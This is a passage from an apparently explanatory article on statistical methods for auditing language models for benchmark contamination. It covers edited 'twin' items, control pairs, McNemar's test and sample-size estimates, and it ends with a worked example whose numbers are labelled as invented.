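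The published and control originals need a similar check. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, require that a classifier given only the text can't separate the possibly leaked items from the clean ones. Six of their test cases failed this check because the two groups of text came from different collections. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 without using the model under audit, so differences in the model's behaviour could have come from differences between the texts rather than from leakage.

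### Scoring the answers a model writes

The auditor should have the model generate its answers as it would in normal use. A common alternative, contrastive scoring, compares the probabilities the model assigns to two prewritten texts, as BLiMP does. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) showed in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* that this method can suggest faults that hardly ever occur in a model's own output.

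Researchers tested the implausible idea that English–German translation systems often replace nouns with "Ding", the German for "thing". They took human translations, replaced a random noun with "Ding", and compared the probabilities of the two versions. A small system trained on a larger one's translations gave the correct version a higher probability 94.7% of the time. The system almost never makes this mistake when it produces its own translations, although the score could be misread as an error in about one sentence in 20.

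The human translations were unlike anything the system would write, so its preferences between two versions of them were weak evidence of its normal behaviour. When Vamvas and Sennrich started from machine translations instead, the figure rose to 98.7%. For a second implausible fault, the wrong grammatical case, it rose from 91.2% to 99.6%.

Twins written or edited by people may be equally unlike a model's own text. A model could assign a higher probability to a sentence containing the original answer and still write the correct answer when asked. If the auditor can only compare probabilities, the result applies only to those probabilities and needs to be confirmed with written answers.

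### Testing the difference

The usual significance test for paired right-or-wrong results is McNemar's test. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the original is right, and *c* the number in which only the twin is right. With the correction used by *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), the statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Pairs with both answers right or both wrong don't enter the formula, because they provide no evidence about which version is harder.

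Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models that had answered the same questions. A formula that ignored the pairing required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as McNemar's test. The reduction comes from the correlation between paired answers, so it should also apply to originals and their twins.

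A significant result shows only that the twins are harder for this model. Evidence of memory has to come from the excess over the control drop, and the control drop is also an estimate with its own uncertainty. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) looked for signs of contamination in models' internal activations and subtracted a baseline estimated from clean items. One result had a p-value of 0.0075 when he treated the baseline as exact. When he included the baseline's uncertainty, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and he no longer counted the result as a detection.

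The test also assumes that pairs are independent. Suppose an auditor writes four twins for each of 100 originals. If a model always gets all four right or all four wrong, the 400 pairs contain only as much information as 100, and the true standard error is twice the calculated one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by resampling whole questions, with all their versions, when calculating an interval. Repeated attempts at one item should also be resampled together.

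Shared passages can cause a more severe version of this problem. In one dataset, the 436 records that Han and colleagues used fell into 30 groups with documents in common, and the largest group held 76% of them. If the groups have sizes *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, the effective number of groups is

*K* = (Σ*n*ᵢ)² / Σ*n*ᵢ²

Here *K* was below two, so the researchers could draw no firm conclusion from hundreds of records.

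An auditor who tests 20 clean models at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes corrections for multiple tests and for clustered items.

### How many pairs an audit needs

The number of pairs an audit needs depends on how often the two members of a pair have different results. If a share *d* of *n* pairs differ in this way, the smallest difference that a study will detect 80% of the time is about 3.42√(*d*/*n*) at the 1% significance level, according to *PolyRoute* (2026). At the 5% level, the constant is 2.8, which gives 6.7 points for 400 pairs with *d* = 0.23.

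A sample can shrink quickly, as Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*. Part of their audit covered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs for AI agents to repair. Earlier work had suggested that models remember which files the published repairs changed. The researchers matched 199 of the bugs to similar bugs outside the benchmark from the same software projects. They then gave models only the project name and the bug report, and asked them to name up to three files that needed changing.

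The researchers removed 98 pairs in which at least one bug report revealed a correct file name, and another pair in which both reports described the same underlying problem. That left 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 was right on 71% of the benchmark bugs and 61% of the others, a gap of 10 points with a 95% interval from −3 to +23. The interval widened to between −13 and +33 when the researchers accounted for the bugs coming from only ten projects.

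This result is compatible with both no memory and a large effect. The first interval implies that the two members of a pair had different results about 45% of the time. At that rate, the team would need about 350 pairs to detect a true 10-point gap 80% of the time. Since half the pairs failed the screening, the team would have had to start with about 700 bugs, more than the benchmark contains. An audit that uses twins should need fewer pairs, because a model's results on two versions of one item usually agree more often than its results on two separate bugs. The auditor still has to allow for discarded items when deciding how many to write.

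A leak that affects only part of a benchmark is harder to find. Shihab and colleagues derive an approximate number of items for an 80% chance of detection at a one-sided 5% level:

*m* ≈ (2.49 / *αe*)²

Here *α* is the share of items that leaked. The other factor, *e*, is the average difference between leaked and clean items on whatever the auditor measures, divided by the standard deviation among clean items. Halving the leaked share therefore quadruples the number of items needed.

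Suppose 10% of a benchmark leaked, and memory widens the gap between original and twin by 60 points on those items, so the average excess drop is six points. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.38 among control pairs, *e* is about 1.6 and the formula gives about 250 pairs. That assumes the auditor knows the control drop exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from an equal number of control pairs, the audit needs about 500 of each. If only 5% of the items leaked, it needs about 2,000 of each.

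The formula is a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues tried it in nine cases where the leaked and clean texts were indistinguishable. With the small sample sizes it gave, the chance of detection was between 1% and 74% instead of the intended 80%. Simulating the planned test on trial data worked better. It gave sample sizes with detection rates between 78.5% and 92% in eight of the cases, but gave no sample size in the ninth.

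In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model on test items in different forms and measured how much this raised the probability it assigned to the leaked items. Exact copies raised it the most, and paraphrases raised it less. Training on the answers alone had no measurable effect, so this method could not have detected that kind of leak with any number of items.

Existing detectors that use text probabilities instead of control pairs have a poor record. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran three of them on models whose training data was largely known, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. One method worked well when it could compare against unseen text of the same kind, but it raised false alarms when the comparison text was different. Another usually failed to detect training data when it had only 2,000 documents,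 which is more than many benchmarks contain.

### Keeping twins private and reserving items

Published twins can end up in training data like any other test item. Opoku and Banahene kept their new questions private until they had finished all the scoring. Even running the audit on a commercial model sends the twins to the company that made the model, so the auditor should write new ones before testing that company's later models.

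Keeping the data private makes an audit harder to verify. Han and colleagues did not release their HotpotQA records, and they acknowledge that others can therefore reproduce only part of their work. An auditor can publish the editing rules and some example pairs, and let outside researchers inspect the remaining pairs if they agree not to distribute them.

Benchmark authors could make later audits much easier by setting aside a random share of their items for auditors before release, as Braun proposes. He calls this share a "matched twin", though it contains different questions from the same pool rather than edited copies of the public ones. Because the split is random, the two sets differ only by chance in difficulty and style. GSM1k had to be matched to the public benchmark after that benchmark's release.

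A reserved set can supply the originals for control pairs, which would remove the largest weakness in most audits. But using one may still understate a leak. When Opoku and Banahene trained two very small models on half of a set of problems, the models' advantage on the public wording seemed to spread to the other half.

*STAMP Your Content* (2025) proposes another precaution, which is to make several paraphrases of each text in a dataset, publish one and keep the others private. If a model later assigns consistently higher probabilities to the published versions than to the private ones, it was probably trained on them. This test requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can detect training on the data but not whether that training raised the model's score.

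### An invented audit of 400 items

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor tests one model on 400 published mathematics problems with free-response numerical answers, along with their twins and reworded versions.

| | Twin right | Twin wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 264 | 76 | 340 |
| Original wrong | 16 | 44 | 60 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

Accuracy is 85% on the originals and 70% on the twins, and pair accuracy is 66%. The model gets only the original right in 76 pairs and only the twin right in 16. McNemar's statistic is (60 − 1)²/92 = 37.8, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84, so the 15-point drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 10.5 to 19.5 points. The model gets 83% of the reworded forms right, so a paraphrase audit would have found a gap of only two points.

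The auditor also has 200 control pairs. The model answers 164 of their originals (82%) and 152 of their twins (76%) correctly. It gets only the original right in 21 pairs and only the twin right in nine. The control drop is therefore six points, which leaves an excess drop of nine points.

The standard error is 2.3 points for the published drop and 2.7 for the control drop. The standard error of the excess is therefore √(2.3² + 2.7²), or about 3.5 points, and its interval runs from about 2 to 16 points. With only 60 control pairs and the same rates, the interval would run from about −2 to 20, so the auditor could not rule out that memory played no part.

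The wrong answers give separate evidence. The model repeats the original answer in 60 of its 120 errors on the published twins and in six of its 48 errors on the control twins. At the control rate of one in eight, about 15 of the 120 errors would do so, about 45 fewer than observed. Harder twins alone would not explain why the model so often gives the original answer.

Together, the two results show that the model probably remembers some of the published answers and gives them when they no longer apply. This conclusion depends on how well the two sets match. If editing made the published problems harder by two points more than it did the control problems, the lower end of the interval for the excess would be close to zero. The original answers to the published problems might also be easier to guess, for example because more of them are round numbers. The auditor can check this by comparing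 the answers in the two sets.

The results don't justify subtracting nine points from the model's score. The model does three points better on the published originals than on the control originals, and six points worse on the published twins than on the control twins. If the sets are equally difficult, memory has raised the benchmark score by about three points. The other six points of the difference come from twins the model could otherwise have solved, but for which it gave the remembered answer to the original. Even the three-point increase could be due to chance, since its interval runs from about −3 to +9.

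The audit also can't identify which items leaked, because the model sometimes gives the original answer on control twins too. It can't show how the answers got into the training data either, since the developer may have trained on the benchmark itself or on web pages that discuss its items.

A larger audit would resolve some of this uncertainty. If the rates stayed the same with 800 published and 800 control pairs, the interval for the excess would narrow to between 5 and 13 points, and a two-point mismatch between the sets would no longer matter much.
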